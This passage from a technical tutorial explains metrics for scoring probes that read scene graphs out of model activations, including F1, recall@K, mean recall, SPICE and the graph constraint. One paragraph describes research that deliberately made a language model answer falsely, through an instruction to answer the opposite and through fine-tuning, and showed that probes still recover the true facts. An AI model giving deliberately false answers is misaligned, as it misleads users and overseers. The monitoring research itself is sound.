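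Researchers usually try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the highest F1. They have to do this on scenes that they don't use for the final score, because a threshold chosen using the test labels can make an uninformative probe look useful. For example, if a rare predicate is true of one object pair among twenty and a probe scores the pairs at random, no threshold fixed in advance gives an expected F1 above 0.10. Placing the threshold just below the true pair's score gives an F1 of $2/(r+1)$, where $r$ is that pair's rank, and this averages 0.26 over the twenty possible ranks. Choosing a separate threshold for each predicate makes the problem worse, since many predicates have only a handful of test examples. Choosing a new threshold for every layer and then comparing the layers also makes it worse.

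### Pooling triplets or averaging scenes

With more than one scene, the researcher can pool the counts and calculate F1 once (micro-averaging), or calculate F1 for each scene and take the mean. Suppose a second, crowded scene has 30 true triplets, and the probe predicts six of them along with four false ones. Its F1 is 12/40, or 0.30, and the mean over the two scenes is 0.51. Pooling gives 10 true positives, 5 false positives and 26 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.39. Calculating F1 from the mean precision and mean recall gives 0.54.

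Pooling gives each triplet the same weight, so scenes with many relations dominate the score. It suits measuring how much of all the relational information a probe recovers. Averaging over scenes is better for measuring the quality of a typical recovered graph, but it needs a rule for empty sets, because precision is undefined when the probe returns nothing and recall is undefined when the true graph has no relations. The formula that converts F1 to the Jaccard index also fails for averages over scenes. In this example, the mean Jaccard index is 0.37, but applying the formula to the mean F1 gives 0.35.

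### Why accuracy over all propositions misleads

Unlike accuracy, the set scores above do not count true negatives, which are the false triplets that the probe correctly leaves out.

Of the 48 possible propositions in the tabletop example, six are in the true graph. A probe that always answers "absent" gets 42 right, so its accuracy is 87.5% although its recall is zero. The real probe gets 46 right, or 95.8%, and its one false triplet is not counted because it concerns cup2. The problem is far larger in Visual Genome, where an image with 11.5 objects and 50 predicates has about 6,000 possible triplets and about six labelled ones, so always answering "absent" would be 99.9% accurate.

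For the same reason, a low error rate per proposition does not guarantee a usable graph. A probe that accepts two thirds of the true propositions and 2% of the false ones has a precision of 83% if one proposition in eight is true, as on the tabletop. If one in a thousand is true, its precision is 3%, because there are many more false propositions for each true one. Precision scores from datasets with different densities of relations are therefore not comparable without further information.

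*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* compares two kinds of probe. "Global" probes predict which of seven boxes holds each object, while 100 binary "local" probes each predict whether one object is in the box that the prompt asks about. That box never holds more than three objects, so at least 97 of the 100 correct local answers are "absent". The researchers therefore also report "non-trivial" accuracy, which covers only the objects that the text mentions. On the language model CodeLlama-13B, this accuracy comes close to 0.9 for the local probes and stays below 0.3 for the global ones. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the contents of one box when the question arrives and keeps no running record of all seven.

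Leaving out unmentioned objects solves the problem for the global probes but not for the local ones. In the paper's example, the text mentions nine objects. Three end up in the box in question, five in other boxes, and one in no box. Global probes that always answer "not present" would be right about one object in nine. Local probes that always answer "absent" would be right about six in nine, well above the researchers' chance level of 0.5.

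They warn about this themselves in an appendix, where they report precision and recall for the "present" answers, pooled over all objects. They also tried the probes at earlier tokens, to see whether the model updates a box's contents as it reads each operation, such as putting a watch into Box 1. The F1 scores below follow from their precision and recall:

| Model | Token that the probe reads | Non-trivial accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
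|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% | .18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% | .23 |
| CodeLlama-13B | box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% | .14 |
| CodeLlama-13B | last token of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% | .60 |

The first and last rows differ by one point in accuracy but by more than a factor of three in F1. If we looked only at accuracy, the contents of a box would seem just as readable in the middle of the text as at the end.

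The loss used in training also affects these figures. The researchers weighted the local probes' loss by inverse class frequency, so that the rare "present" examples would count as much as the common "absent" ones. With this weighting, an output of 0.5 from a well-fitted probe corresponds to a probability equal to the base rate, which here is at most 3%. The probe therefore predicts "present" on weak evidence, which raises recall and lowers precision. A threshold chosen on the dataset's 10% development split might have given a higher F1.

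### When precision is meaningful

Precision should penalize a probe only for predicting false triplets. It does so on generated scenes, but in photographs most true relations have no label, so precision can also penalize correct predictions.

Because the true tabletop graph is missing some labels, F1 can fall when the probe recovers another correct relation. If the probe also recovered "book next to cup", which holds but has no label, its F1 against the existing labels would fall from 0.73 to 0.67. If this triplet and the three missing "under" relations were added to the true graph, recovering the triplet would instead raise F1 from 0.53 to 0.63.

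Recall has a milder version of the same problem. It is still a fair estimate if the labelled relations are a random sample of the true ones, but annotators tend to label relations that are salient and easy to name, so recall measures how well a probe recovers those relations.

#### Explicit negative labels

One remedy is to record which triplets are false. *Haystack*, by Lorenz, Barthel and colleagues, is a dataset that does this for rare predicates. A trained scene graph generator, VCTree, searched 11 million photographs for object pairs that might have a given relation, such as "jumping from". Annotators saw one pair and one predicate at a time and marked the predicate as correct or incorrect, or marked the pair as having no relation. The dataset contains more than 25,000 labels on over 11,300 images. Only 9% of the proposals for rare predicates were correct.

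Lorenz and colleagues can use the negatives to score each predicate separately. Their Predicate ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive pair gets a higher score for the predicate than a randomly chosen negative pair. It needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the scores of other predicates. VCTree reaches 0.91 for "playing with", although its ranked recall for the same predicate on an older test set is zero. Apparently, it scores the predicate higher where it applies, but not high enough to rank among the top triplets. However, the average ROC-AUC over rare predicates is only 0.63, where chance is 0.5.

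That average depends on where the negatives came from. VCTree, a trained generator, proposed the pairs, so most of the negatives are plausible candidates and are harder to separate from the positives than random pairs would be. A probe tested on random negatives could score much higher without being any better.

A second Haystack metric, Predicate Dominance Overestimation (PDO), measures how often a predicate displaces others. For each labelled pair, the generator ranks all $n$ predicates. Precision at cut-off $k$ is the share of positives among the pairs that have predicate $p$ in their top $k$. PDO is 1 minus the mean of this precision over $k=1,\dots,n-1$. A companion metric does the same with recall. Lorenz and colleagues describe both metrics as robust to unbalanced labels, but only the recall metric is. If the ranks were unrelated to the truth, precision at every cut-off would be about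 equal to the share of positives, so PDO would be about 0.91 for a predicate with 9% positives and 0.60 for one with 40%. PDO can compare generators on one predicate, but comparing predicates also requires their shares of positives.

#### Treating missing labels as unknown

*ReLIC-SGG* (Hosseini, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) changes how a generator is trained instead of changing the labels. It distinguishes whether a triplet is annotated ($y$) from whether it is true ($z$). An annotated triplet is true ($y=1$ implies $z=1$), but an unannotated one may be true or false. The generator estimates the probability that an unlabelled triplet is true, partly from a network of links between predicates. For example, "standing on" implies "on", and "in front of" excludes "behind". The generator then learns from probable positives and reliable negatives, and gives uncertain cases less weight. Probe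 training needs the same caution, because a probe trained to answer "absent" for every missing label learns the annotators' habits along with the relations.

To test their scene graph generator, Hosseini and colleagues checked some of the confident predictions that had no label and listed the true ones. Their generator recovers 45.7% of these missing relations, compared with 21.4% for Zellers and colleagues' generator, Motifs. This is weak evidence for the size of the advantage, because the list omits relations that no system predicted confidently and favours whichever system supplied the predictions. On the standard benchmark, too, the paper's baseline scores "follow the typical reported range" of earlier work, so they may not come from reruns under identical conditions.

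Finding missing relations is also a form of recall, and more guesses make it easier. When Hosseini and colleagues raised the number of candidate predicates per pair from 15 to 30, the share of missing relations found rose from 45.7% to 46.3%, while the share of duplicate or contradictory predictions rose from 9.3% to 15.4%. Contradictions reveal errors even without labels, because if a probe recovers both "book on table" and "book under table", at least one is false.

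For a probe on photographs, a modest amount of checking would make precision usable. The researcher draws a random sample of the recovered triplets that have no label and has annotators judge them. If a share $f$ of the sample is true, the corrected precision is

$$\frac{TP+f\cdot FP}{TP+FP}$$

With $f=0.5$, a measured precision of 0.30 becomes 0.65. The sample must be random because the most confident triplets are more likely to be true than the rest.

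### SPICE

*SPICE* (Anderson et al., 2016) applies F1 to image captions. A parser turns the candidate caption and the human reference captions into scene graphs, and the metric breaks each graph into tuples: (cup) for an object, (cup, red) for an attribute and (cup, on, table) for a relation. It then computes precision, recall and F1 as for triplets. Two tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form or belong to the same group of synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database. "Sofa" therefore matches "couch", which strict comparison of labels would count as an error. But a synonym rule alone gives no credit when one graph has "standing on" and the other has "on", because the first implies the second but is not a synonym for it.

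*Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* (2022) describes how SPICE merges the graphs of all reference captions before the comparison. Merging reduces missing labels, since a relation that one person left out may appear in another person's caption. It also lowers recall, because a single caption rarely covers everything that several people mentioned.

SPICE compares words and does not match objects by location. On the tabletop, cup and cup2 both become (cup), (cup, red) and (cup, on, table), and a set contains each tuple only once. At a threshold of 0.5, the recovered graph therefore has ten distinct tuples, nine of which are correct. The error is the green book. The true graph has 14 tuples, so precision is 9/10, recall is 9/14 and F1 is 0.75. If cup2 counted as a separate object, it would add three false tuples and F1 would be 0.67. SPICE therefore does not penalize duplicates,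 and it cannot distinguish a scene with one red cup from one with five.

Parsing errors also affect SPICE. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) gives an example in which the parser misreads the candidate caption, which may distort the score. A probe that outputs tuples directly avoids this step. If a researcher instead asks the model to describe the scene and compares the description with the probe's graph, parser errors count only against the model. SPICE can also be calculated separately for objects, attributes and relations, which matters for probes because the pooled score can be high even when the relations are poor. In the tabletop scene, eight of the 14 true tuples are objects and attributes.

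### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) comes closest to recovering a full graph from a frozen language model. Each text describes two people and gives each a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Each text therefore contains six propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), which are triplets in different notation. A program draws the propositions first and the texts are based on them, so the labels are complete for these three predicates and precision is meaningful.

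The probes work in two stages. In the first, a linear probe for each domain (names, countries, occupations and foods) runs on every token of the text. It has one direction per value, which is the mean activation for that value minus the average over all values. It outputs the value whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if no dot product exceeds a threshold. The second stage attaches each country, occupation and food to one of the names. The predicate doesn't need a separate probe because a country, for example, can only be the object of LivesIn.

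To attach a value to a name, the method needs a measure of whether two activations belong together. Feng and colleagues start from a text about two people and shift the activations of the names and values to the midpoint between the two, which erases the information about which goes with which. The model then has to guess. Next, they nudge a name's activation in direction $x$ and a value's in direction $y$, and measure the average probability $F(x,y)$ of a correct answer. Where the two directions jointly restore the link, $F$ rises above 0.5. The matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla_x\nabla_y F$, summarises all such pairs of directions. From its leading 50 directions $U$ and their strengths $S$ they define the similarity

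$$d(Z_s,Z_t)=Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

and each value goes to the name with which it has the highest similarity.

They fitted the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on the model Tulu-2-13b with three kinds of text: new templates, short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the templates, and Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison they put questions about the same facts to the model itself. The scores are averages over texts:

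| Text | Probe: Jaccard | Probe: exact match | Questions: Jaccard | Questions: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| templates | .99 | .97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| stories | .90 | .55 | .98 | .93 |
| Spanish stories | .78 | .26 | .78 | .40 |

A Jaccard index of 0.90 is consistent with an exact match of 0.55. Exact matches have a Jaccard index of 1, so the 45% of stories with an error must average about $(0.90-0.55)/0.45\approx0.78$. With six true propositions, leaving one out gives 5/6, or 0.83, and getting one wrong gives 5/7, or 0.71. The typical error therefore involves about one proposition. In Spanish the two methods have the same Jaccard index, but the model's answers are completely right more often, so its answers with errors must have a lower average Jaccard index.

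More of the missed exact matches seem to come from errors in reading the values than from errors in attaching them. The four domain probes find the complete set of values in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of stories. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in 68% of stories, while the full probe gets an exact match in 55%. In Spanish, the corresponding figures are 35% and 26%, and the food probe is the weakest at 58%.

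The second stage needs a higher baseline than random guessing, which Feng and colleagues note would score near zero because each domain has between 14 and 60 values. A probe that reads every value correctly but assigns them all to one person gets three propositions right and three wrong, for a Jaccard index of 3/9. Feng and colleagues got about the same score when they replaced the 50 directions with random ones, with 0.33 on templates, 0.32 on stories and an exact match of zero. The rise from about a third to 0.90 is the evidence that the activations link people to their attributes.

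The scores also hold only for texts with two people. In a text with three, the similarity did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although swapping activations within the 50 directions still changed which attribute the model assigned to each person.

Feng and colleagues then made the model's answers unreliable. When they put "Always answer the opposite." before the stories, the Jaccard index of the answers fell from 0.98 to 0.48, while the probes' index stayed at 0.90. They also fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly in Spanish, and its score on the Spanish stories fell to zero. The probes still recovered most of the facts, scoring 0.68, but their exact match, the share of texts for which they recovered the complete set of facts, fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

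## Recall@K and mean recall@K

F1 depends on a confidence threshold that the researcher has to choose. Recall@K (R@K) fixes the number of triplets instead. For each scene, the researcher

1. ranks the recovered triplets by confidence,
2. keeps the first K,
3. matches the recovered objects to true objects,
4. discards every kept triplet that contains an unmatched object, and
5. divides the number of true triplets among the rest by the number of triplets in the true graph.

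The score for the dataset is the average over scenes. If $A_K$ is the set of triplets left after step 4 and $B$ is the set of true triplets, the score for one scene is

$$R@K=\frac{|A_K\cap B|}{|B|}$$

In the tabletop example, the first three triplets are "cup on table", "cup2 on table" and "book on table". Cup2 matches no object in the true graph, so only two of the three count and R@3 is 2/6. The fourth triplet, "cup next to book", is correct, so R@4 is 3/6. Standard recall@K also allows only one predicate per ordered pair of objects, but this doesn't change the top four triplets here.

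R@K depends only on the order of the confidences. Scene graph generators usually compute a triplet's confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the subject's class, the object's class and the predicate, as Knyazev, de Vries and colleagues note in *Graph Density-Aware Losses for Novel Compositions in Scene Graph Generation* (2020). A researcher who trains a separate probe for each predicate has to merge the probes' outputs into one ranking, although their confidences may not be comparable. For example, giving a rare predicate's positive examples more weight in training raises that probe's confidences and moves its triplets up the list. R@K can then change even if no probe separates its own true pairs from false ones any better.

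### Origin in visual relationship detection

Lu, Krishna and colleagues (2016) introduced recall@K to the field in *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors*. Their task was to find triplets such as (person, riding, horse) in a photograph and draw a box around each object. They collected 5,000 photographs with 37,993 labelled relationships, using 100 object classes and 70 predicates. Because many true relations had no label, they reported R@50 and R@100 as their main scores instead of average precision.

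Lu and colleagues' trained system had an R@100 of 14.7% when it had to detect the objects and 47.9% when it was given them. They attribute the difference largely to detection errors. With the objects given, every system they tested except two of the weakest scored the same at K = 50 as at K = 100. These systems probably had fewer than 50 pairs to label per image and gave each pair one predicate. If so, all their answers fit in the first 50 places, and the score was the share of true relations with the right predicate.

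They also calculated the R@100 of random guessing as 0.00014, since there are 100 × 70 × 100 combinations of subject class, predicate and object class. A probe that receives the objects has much better odds. If it ranks all propositions about $n$ objects at random, its expected recall is

$$\frac{K}{n(n-1)|P|}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of predicates. With the 18 objects that Lu and colleagues give as their average per image, this is 0.0047 for K = 100, over thirty times their figure. For the tabletop scene and K = 3, it is 3/48, or about 0.06.

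### Places lost to spurious and duplicate objects

Cup2 takes second place in the tabletop ranking. Without it, "cup next to book" would move up to third and R@3 would be 3/6. The probe would have learned nothing more about the scene, so R@3 partly measures how cleanly the probe separates objects.

The loss grows quickly if a model duplicates many objects. Suppose a slot model holds $c$ copies of every object and the probe reads the same relations from each copy. Every relation then appears $c^2$ times in the ranking, once for each combination of a subject copy and an object copy, but only one of these entries has two matched objects. If $c = 2$, only about 12 of the first 50 places can produce a hit. Object detectors avoid most duplicates by dropping boxes that overlap heavily with a more confident box. A slot probe needs a similar step before the ranking for R@K to measure mainly relations.

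Results from trained generators fit this explanation. *Scene Graph Generation from Objects, Phrases and Region Captions* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2017) reports recall at both K = 50 and K = 100. With the true boxes (PredCls), the larger K raised recall from 67.0% to 71.0%, a relative gain of 6%. When the generator had to detect the objects (SGGen), recall rose from 10.7% to 14.2%, a relative gain of about a third. Relative to the number in the top 50, more true triplets ranked 51st to 100th in the second setting, where candidate objects are more numerous and less reliable.

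### Choosing K

Most papers set $K$ to 20, 50 or 100. R@K cannot exceed $K/|B|$, so the highest possible score at a given $K$ depends on the scene. The tabletop scene has six true triplets, so even a perfect probe would have an R@3 of 3/6.

A fixed K can be too small for generated scenes with complete spatial labels. Ten objects at different horizontal positions have 45 true "left of" relations and 45 true "right of" relations, so R@50 cannot exceed 56%. Photographs have the same problem when annotators label many spatial relations. Knyazev and colleagues found that, on average, 6% of the object pairs in a Visual Genome test image have a label, compared with 17% in GQA, a cleaned and more densely labelled version of Visual Genome. Without "to the left of" and "to the right of", GQA's figure falls to 3%, so including these two predicates can determine whether a K of 50 is large enough.

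K can be too large for small scenes. The tabletop has only 48 possible propositions, so a probe that ranked all of them in any order would get the highest possible R@50. R@100 on Visual Genome has a milder form of this problem. An average image has about 120 ordered object pairs, so if the true boxes are given and each pair contributes one predicate, the top 100 predictions include most of the pairs. R@100 then mainly tests the choice of predicate and hardly tests whether the probe can identify which pairs are related.

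In SGBench, Lorenz and colleagues also allow K to be a multiple of the number of true triplets in each image. R@×1 keeps as many triplets as the true graph contains, and R@×10 keeps ten times as many. At ×1, the numbers of kept and true triplets are equal, so precision, recall and F1 are equal too. Without the one-predicate rule, the tabletop probe has an R@×1 of 4/6. This method needs no threshold, but it uses the size of the true graph, which would be unknown for a new scene.

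Small values of K also make recall much less tolerant of missing labels. At ×1, each true but unlabelled triplet near the top takes a place that a labelled one could have had, while at ×10 there is usually room for both.

Lorenz and colleagues scored eight trained generators on PSG, a dataset of photographs with segmentation masks and 56 predicates. These are the results for four of them, in percent:

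| Trained generator | R@×1 | R@20 | R@50 | R@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCTree | 16.0 | 20.6 | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| PSGTR | 19.8 | 30.7 | 35.1 | 35.6 |
| Pair-Net | 18.4 | 28.5 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| HiLo | 25.2 | 40.7 | 48.7 | 51.4 |

HiLo's recall doubles from 25.2% to 51.4% with no change in the generator. The choice of K can even change how systems rank. PSGTR is ahead of Pair-Net up to K = 50 but behind it at K = 100. A probe's score therefore means little without its K, and scores at several values of K are more informative than a single score.

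R@50 and R@×10 had a correlation of about 0.9998 across the eight generators, so relative K adds little within one dataset. Lorenz and colleagues recommend it for comparing datasets, where a fixed K would favour the dataset with fewer labels per image.

### Mean recall@K

In R@K, frequent predicates dominate. A probe that recovers every "on" and nothing else can score well on photographs, where "on" is one of the most common labels. Mean recall@K (mR@K) computes recall for each predicate and then averages over predicates with equal weights. Lorenz and colleagues credit it to two papers, one of which is Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts*, the source of VCTree. The usual formula is

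$$mR@K=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{1}{|I_p|}\sum_{i\in I_p}\frac{|A_{K,i}^{(p)}\cap B_i^{(p)}|}{|B_i^{(p)}|}$$

where $I_p$ is the set of scenes whose true graph contains predicate $p$, and the superscript $(p)$ restricts a set to triplets with that predicate. All predicates still share one list of K triplets.

The true tabletop graph has three "on" triplets, two "left of" and one "next to". It has no "under", so that predicate drops out.

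| K | Triplet in this place | R@K | mR@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup on table | .17 | .11 |
| 2 | cup2 on table | .17 | .11 |
| 3 | book on table | .33 | .22 |
| 4 | cup next to book | .50 | .56 |

"Cup next to book" adds as much to mean recall as all three "on" triplets would together.

The two scores differ widely on Visual Genome. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) reran several trained generators in PredCls for *Rethinking the Evaluation of Unbiased Scene Graph Generation*. Motifs, from Zellers and colleagues, had an R@50 of 65.6% but an mR@50 of only 16.0%, so it recovered few triplets with rare predicates. Giving rare predicates more weight in training raised mR@50 to 30.8% and lowered R@50 to 36.1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the graph is for, and readers can't see the trade-off if a paper reports only one of the scores.

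Tang and colleagues reported that VCTree's mR@100 in PredCls was 4.1 points higher than Motifs'. When Li and colleagues reran the models, the difference was 0.9 points (18.1% against 17.2%). Much of the original advantage may therefore come from differences in implementation.

#### The order of averaging

Lorenz and colleagues define mean recall differently, averaging first over the predicates present in each image and then over images. Suppose that 100 scenes all contain "on", that one of them also contains "under", and that a probe recovers every "on" but misses the "under". Averaging each predicate over scenes first gives $(1+0)/2=0.50$. Averaging within each scene first gives 99 scenes a score of 1 and one scene 0.5, for a mean of 0.995. The second method largely undoes the correction, because a predicate that occurs in few scenes affects few of the scores. Papers that report mR@K should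 state which order they use.

#### Predicates with few kinds of object pair

Weighting predicates equally also makes mean recall easy to raise by exploiting a few rare ones. In Visual Genome, "on" links more than 4,000 kinds of object pair, while "flying in" links only two, (kites, snow) and (planes, planes). Li and colleagues changed Motifs' prediction to "flying in" for every such pair, without looking at the images. This raised mR@100 from 17.2% to 18.4%. Since the score averages 50 predicates, the gain corresponds to about 60 points of recall on "flying in" alone. Applying the same trick to six predicates raised the score to 22.9%, a larger gain than Tang and colleagues reported for a new architecture.

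A probe that receives the object labels could learn the same shortcut from its training set. Mean recall is therefore stronger evidence about relations when the same object pairs occur with different predicates, which researchers can arrange in generated scenes.

### Independent mean recall

Mean recall gives every predicate equal weight in the average, but triplets with different predicates are still ranked together for the same K places. Li and colleagues argue that this is unfair to predicates with near-synonyms. Most generators use a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all predicates for a pair of objects add up to 1. If a cat is "watching", "looking at" and "in front of" a laptop, an ideal generator has to divide the probability among all three, giving each about a third. A triplet whose predicate has no near-synonym then ranks above them.

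For pairs labelled "wearing", a version of Motifs trained with extra weight on rare predicates gave high raw scores to "wears", "has" and "in" as well as "wearing". The softmax split the probability among them, so "wearing" got a lower probability than a predicate such as "parked on", which has fewer alternatives.

Their independent mean recall (IMR) gives each predicate its own ranking and its own K places. It then averages over images and predicates as in the usual mean recall. On the tabletop, "cup left of book" is fifth overall but first among the "left of" triplets. Without the one-predicate rule, IMR@1 is

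$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac13+\frac12+1\right)\approx 0.61$$

As expected from the argument, the weighted version of Motifs in PredCls had clearly higher recall for "wearing", "of" and "watching" under IMR@20 than under mR@50, and almost the same recall for "parked on".

However, the separation seems incomplete. If each predicate's ranking included all 120 or so ordered pairs in an average image, even a random order would place about 40% of that predicate's true pairs in the first 50, but unmodified Motifs has an IMR@50 of only 17.5%. Each pair probably enters only the ranking of its most probable predicate, so predicates would still compete within a pair.

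IMR is also vulnerable to shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested a baseline that uses only training statistics on which subjects and objects occur with each predicate. Without using the image, it had an IMR@20 of 39.0%, higher than any trained generator in their PredCls comparison, although its R@50 was only 15.5%. They propose a weighted version, wIMR, which gives a predicate with $n_c$ kinds of object pair the weight

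$$w_c=\frac{n_c^{\tau}}{\sum_k n_k^{\tau}}$$

with $\tau=0.5$. "On" then counts roughly 45 times as much as "flying in". On wIMR@20, the statistical baseline falls behind all the generators that had been adjusted to favour rare predicates, but it still beats unmodified Motifs and VCTree.

For separate logistic probes, which have no softmax, IMR also tests whether each probe ranks its own pairs well, regardless of how its confidences compare with those of other probes. If IMR is high and mR@K is low, the relations may be readable, and the problem may be how the researcher merged the rankings.

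### Weighted triplet recall

Averaging over scenes causes a different problem. Knyazev and colleagues point out that an R@100 of 50% can be poor for an image with two true triplets and excellent for one with hundreds. For an image with 200 true triplets, 50% is the highest possible score. The scene average also gives each triplet in the two-triplet image 100 times as much weight as each triplet in the 200-triplet image.

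The effect is largest when a researcher evaluates only rare triplets, because each image contains few of them. In the Visual Genome test set, 4,519 images contain triplets that never occur in training, with an average of 1.7 such triplets per image. Many of these images have only one, so their recall can only be 0% or 100%.

Knyazev and colleagues therefore pool the triplets of all test images. For each true triplet $t$, they take the object pair as given and find the rank of $t$ among the system's predictions for that pair. Weighted triplet recall is

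$$wR_{tr}@K=\sum_t w_t\,[\mathrm{rank}_t\le K],\qquad w_t=\frac{1/(n_t+1)}{\sum_{s}1/(n_s+1)}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $n_t$ is the number of times the same combination of labels occurs in the training set. Suppose the test set has two triplets, "cup on table", seen 99 times in training, and "cup on surfboard", never seen. Their weights are in the ratio 1 to 100, so a system that gets only the first right scores about 1%.

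To check the metric, Knyazev and colleagues scored a baseline that ignores the image and predicts the most frequent predicates for the two object classes. In PredCls at K = 5, the baseline had an unweighted triplet recall of 89.8%, compared with 86.6% for the trained generator of Xu and colleagues. With the weights, the baseline fell to 31.0% and the generator to 51.3%, so the weighted metric separates the two much better. It also favours what the paper set out to improve, as the paper's new training loss raised the generator's weighted recall by 7.1 points and its ordinary R@50 by 3.4.

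The metric is computed only over the true pairs, so spurious objects and false relations between unrelated objects don't lower it. It suits a probe that is given its objects, but it can't show whether the recovered graph is usable. The value of $n_t$ could come from the probe's training set or from the frozen model's pretraining data. The probe's set is easy to count, but "cup on table" may have appeared millions of times in pretraining, and these counts are usually unknown. If the probe's training set contains every combination equally often, all weights are equal and the metric becomes ordinary top-K accuracy.

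### The ceiling set by missed objects

However large K is, recall cannot exceed the share of true triplets whose subject and object both have a match. Lorenz and colleagues call this share R@∞:

$$R@\infty=\frac{|\{(s,p,o)\in B:\ s\text{ and }o\text{ have a match}\}|}{|B|}$$

For the tabletop, where the probe missed the lamp, R@∞ is 4/6. If the probe had missed the table instead, it would have lost three triplets and the ceiling would be 3/6. The ceiling depends on how many relations the missed objects have, while instance recall, the share of true objects with a match, would be 3/4 in both cases. mR@∞ is the average of the ceilings for each predicate. For the tabletop, these are 2/3 for "on", 1/2 for "left of" and 1 for "next to", so mR@∞ is 0.72.

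If a probe found each object independently with probability $q$, it could recover a fraction $q^2$ of the triplets on average. Real ceilings can be much higher. On PSG, VCTree has an instance recall of 52.1%, which would give a ceiling of 27%, but its mR@∞ is 45.9%. Pair-Net's mR@∞ of 76.6% exceeds its instance recall of 75.0%. Since a triplet needs both objects, this can happen only if the objects in labelled relations are easier to find than the average object. Annotators probably describe relations mostly between large, prominent objects.

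Dividing a score by its ceiling gives the share of the reachable triplets that the system recovered, with each predicate weighted equally if the score is mean recall. For the same trained generators on PSG, with the first three columns in percent:

| Trained generator | Instance recall | mR@∞ | mR@50 | mR@50 / mR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCTree | 52.1 | 45.9 | 10.1 | .22 |
| PSGTR | 65.9 | 66.2 | 21.2 | .32 |
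| Pair-Net | 75.0 | 76.6 | 24.5 | .32 |
| HiLo | 73.1 | 75.6 | 37.8 | .50 |

Pair-Net's mean recall is 2.4 times VCTree's. Its ceiling is 1.67 times as high and its ratio is 1.45 times as high, so better object detection accounts for somewhat more of the advantage than better relation prediction does. PSGTR and Pair-Net have the same ratio, so the difference between their scores comes from the ceiling. HiLo and Pair-Net have nearly the same ceiling, so HiLo's lead comes from more accurate relation prediction between the objects it detects.

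Dividing by the ceiling, R@∞, does not remove every effect of object errors. R@∞ accounts for missed objects, but not for places in the top K taken by triples with spurious objects. On the tabletop, R@3 divided by the ceiling is 2/4. Without the spurious cup2, the ratio would be 3/4, although the ceiling would be the same. A ratio below 1 can also come from a poor ranking, even if the probe would choose the right predicate for every pair.

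Like attribute accuracy over matched objects, the ratio can favour a probe that finds only the easy objects. To compare two probes on relations alone, a researcher can score both on the triplets whose objects both probes found, or give both probes the true masks, which raises the ceiling to 1.

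## The graph constraint and its removal

The graph constraint keeps only the most confident predicate for each ordered pair of objects. It applies before the top K triplets are selected, so every predicate it removes frees a place for another pair. Without the constraint, a pair can contribute several triplets. The score is then called ngR@K, for "no graph constraint", or mNgR@K when it is averaged over predicates.

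In the tabletop example, the constraint first changes recall at K = 5. "Cup next to book" (.80) and "cup left of book" (.70) belong to the same ordered pair, so the constraint removes "cup left of book", although both are true. Fifth place then goes to "book left of cup", which is false. R@5 is 3/6 with the constraint and 4/6 without it. With the constraint, recall for "left of" alone is zero, even though the probe gave one of the two true "left of" triplets a confidence of .70. The zero could therefore wrongly suggest that the probe cannot read this relation.

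### Origin of the two settings

Lu and colleagues, who brought recall@K to the field, counted only the top predicate for each pair, as did Xu and colleagues. Newell and Deng (2017), in *Pixels to Graphs by Associative Embedding*, dropped this rule. Their trained generator detects each relation at the image point halfway between the two objects and can report up to six relations there. It can therefore output several relations for one pair, and they scored all of them. In PredCls, where the system gets the true boxes and labels, its R@50 was 68.0%, compared with 44.8% for the generator of Xu and colleagues, which followed the rule.

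Zellers and colleagues named the two settings and rescored Newell and Deng's saved predictions with the constraint. R@50 fell to 54.2%, so the scoring rule accounted for about 14 points of Newell and Deng's 23-point lead. In SGGen, where the system gets only the image, Newell and Deng's score fell from 9.7% to 8.1%, still more than twice Xu and colleagues' 3.4%.

Some settings fall between applying the graph constraint and removing it. *Visual Relationship Detection with Internal and External Linguistic Knowledge Distillation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2017) keeps the $k$ most confident predicates for each pair. Setting $k=1$ gives the graph constraint, and setting $k=70$, the number of predicates in the paper's dataset, removes it. *Spatial-Temporal Transformer for Dynamic Scene Graph Generation* (2021) adds a "semi constraint", which keeps every predicate whose confidence exceeds a threshold.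 In the tabletop example, a threshold of 0.5 would keep both true relations between the cup and the book but drop "book under table".

### The highest possible score

Under the constraint, even a perfect probe misses a relation if some pair has two. If it finds every object, its highest possible recall is

$$\frac{\text{ordered pairs with at least one true relation}}{\text{true triplets}}$$

The six true triplets of the tabletop scene involve only five ordered pairs, so the highest possible score under the constraint is 5/6. The probe also misses the lamp, which limits it to 3/6 with the constraint and 4/6 without it. R@∞, as Lorenz and colleagues define it, ignores the constraint, so its value of 4/6 is higher than the probe's constrained score can be.

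The graph constraint hardly matters for photographs, because annotators rarely give a pair of objects two labels. Zellers and colleagues found more than one label on 5% of the edges in Visual Genome. If each of those edges has two, the highest possible recall under the constraint is about 95%.

Generated scenes can have a much lower ceiling. Suppose a program labels every ordered pair of objects "left of" or "right of", and also "in front of" or "behind". Each pair then has two true predicates, so constrained recall cannot exceed 50%. A nearly perfect probe might score 48% on such scenes, which looks mediocre unless the researcher also reports the ceiling.

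### Chance levels

If a probe identifies the four tabletop objects but ranks the 48 candidate triplets at random, its expected recall without the graph constraint is 20/48 at K = 20 and 1 at K = 50.

With the constraint, random guessing picks one of four predicates for each of the 12 ordered pairs. All 12 resulting triplets fit into the top 20, and each true triplet has a 1/4 chance of being among them, so expected recall is 1/4.

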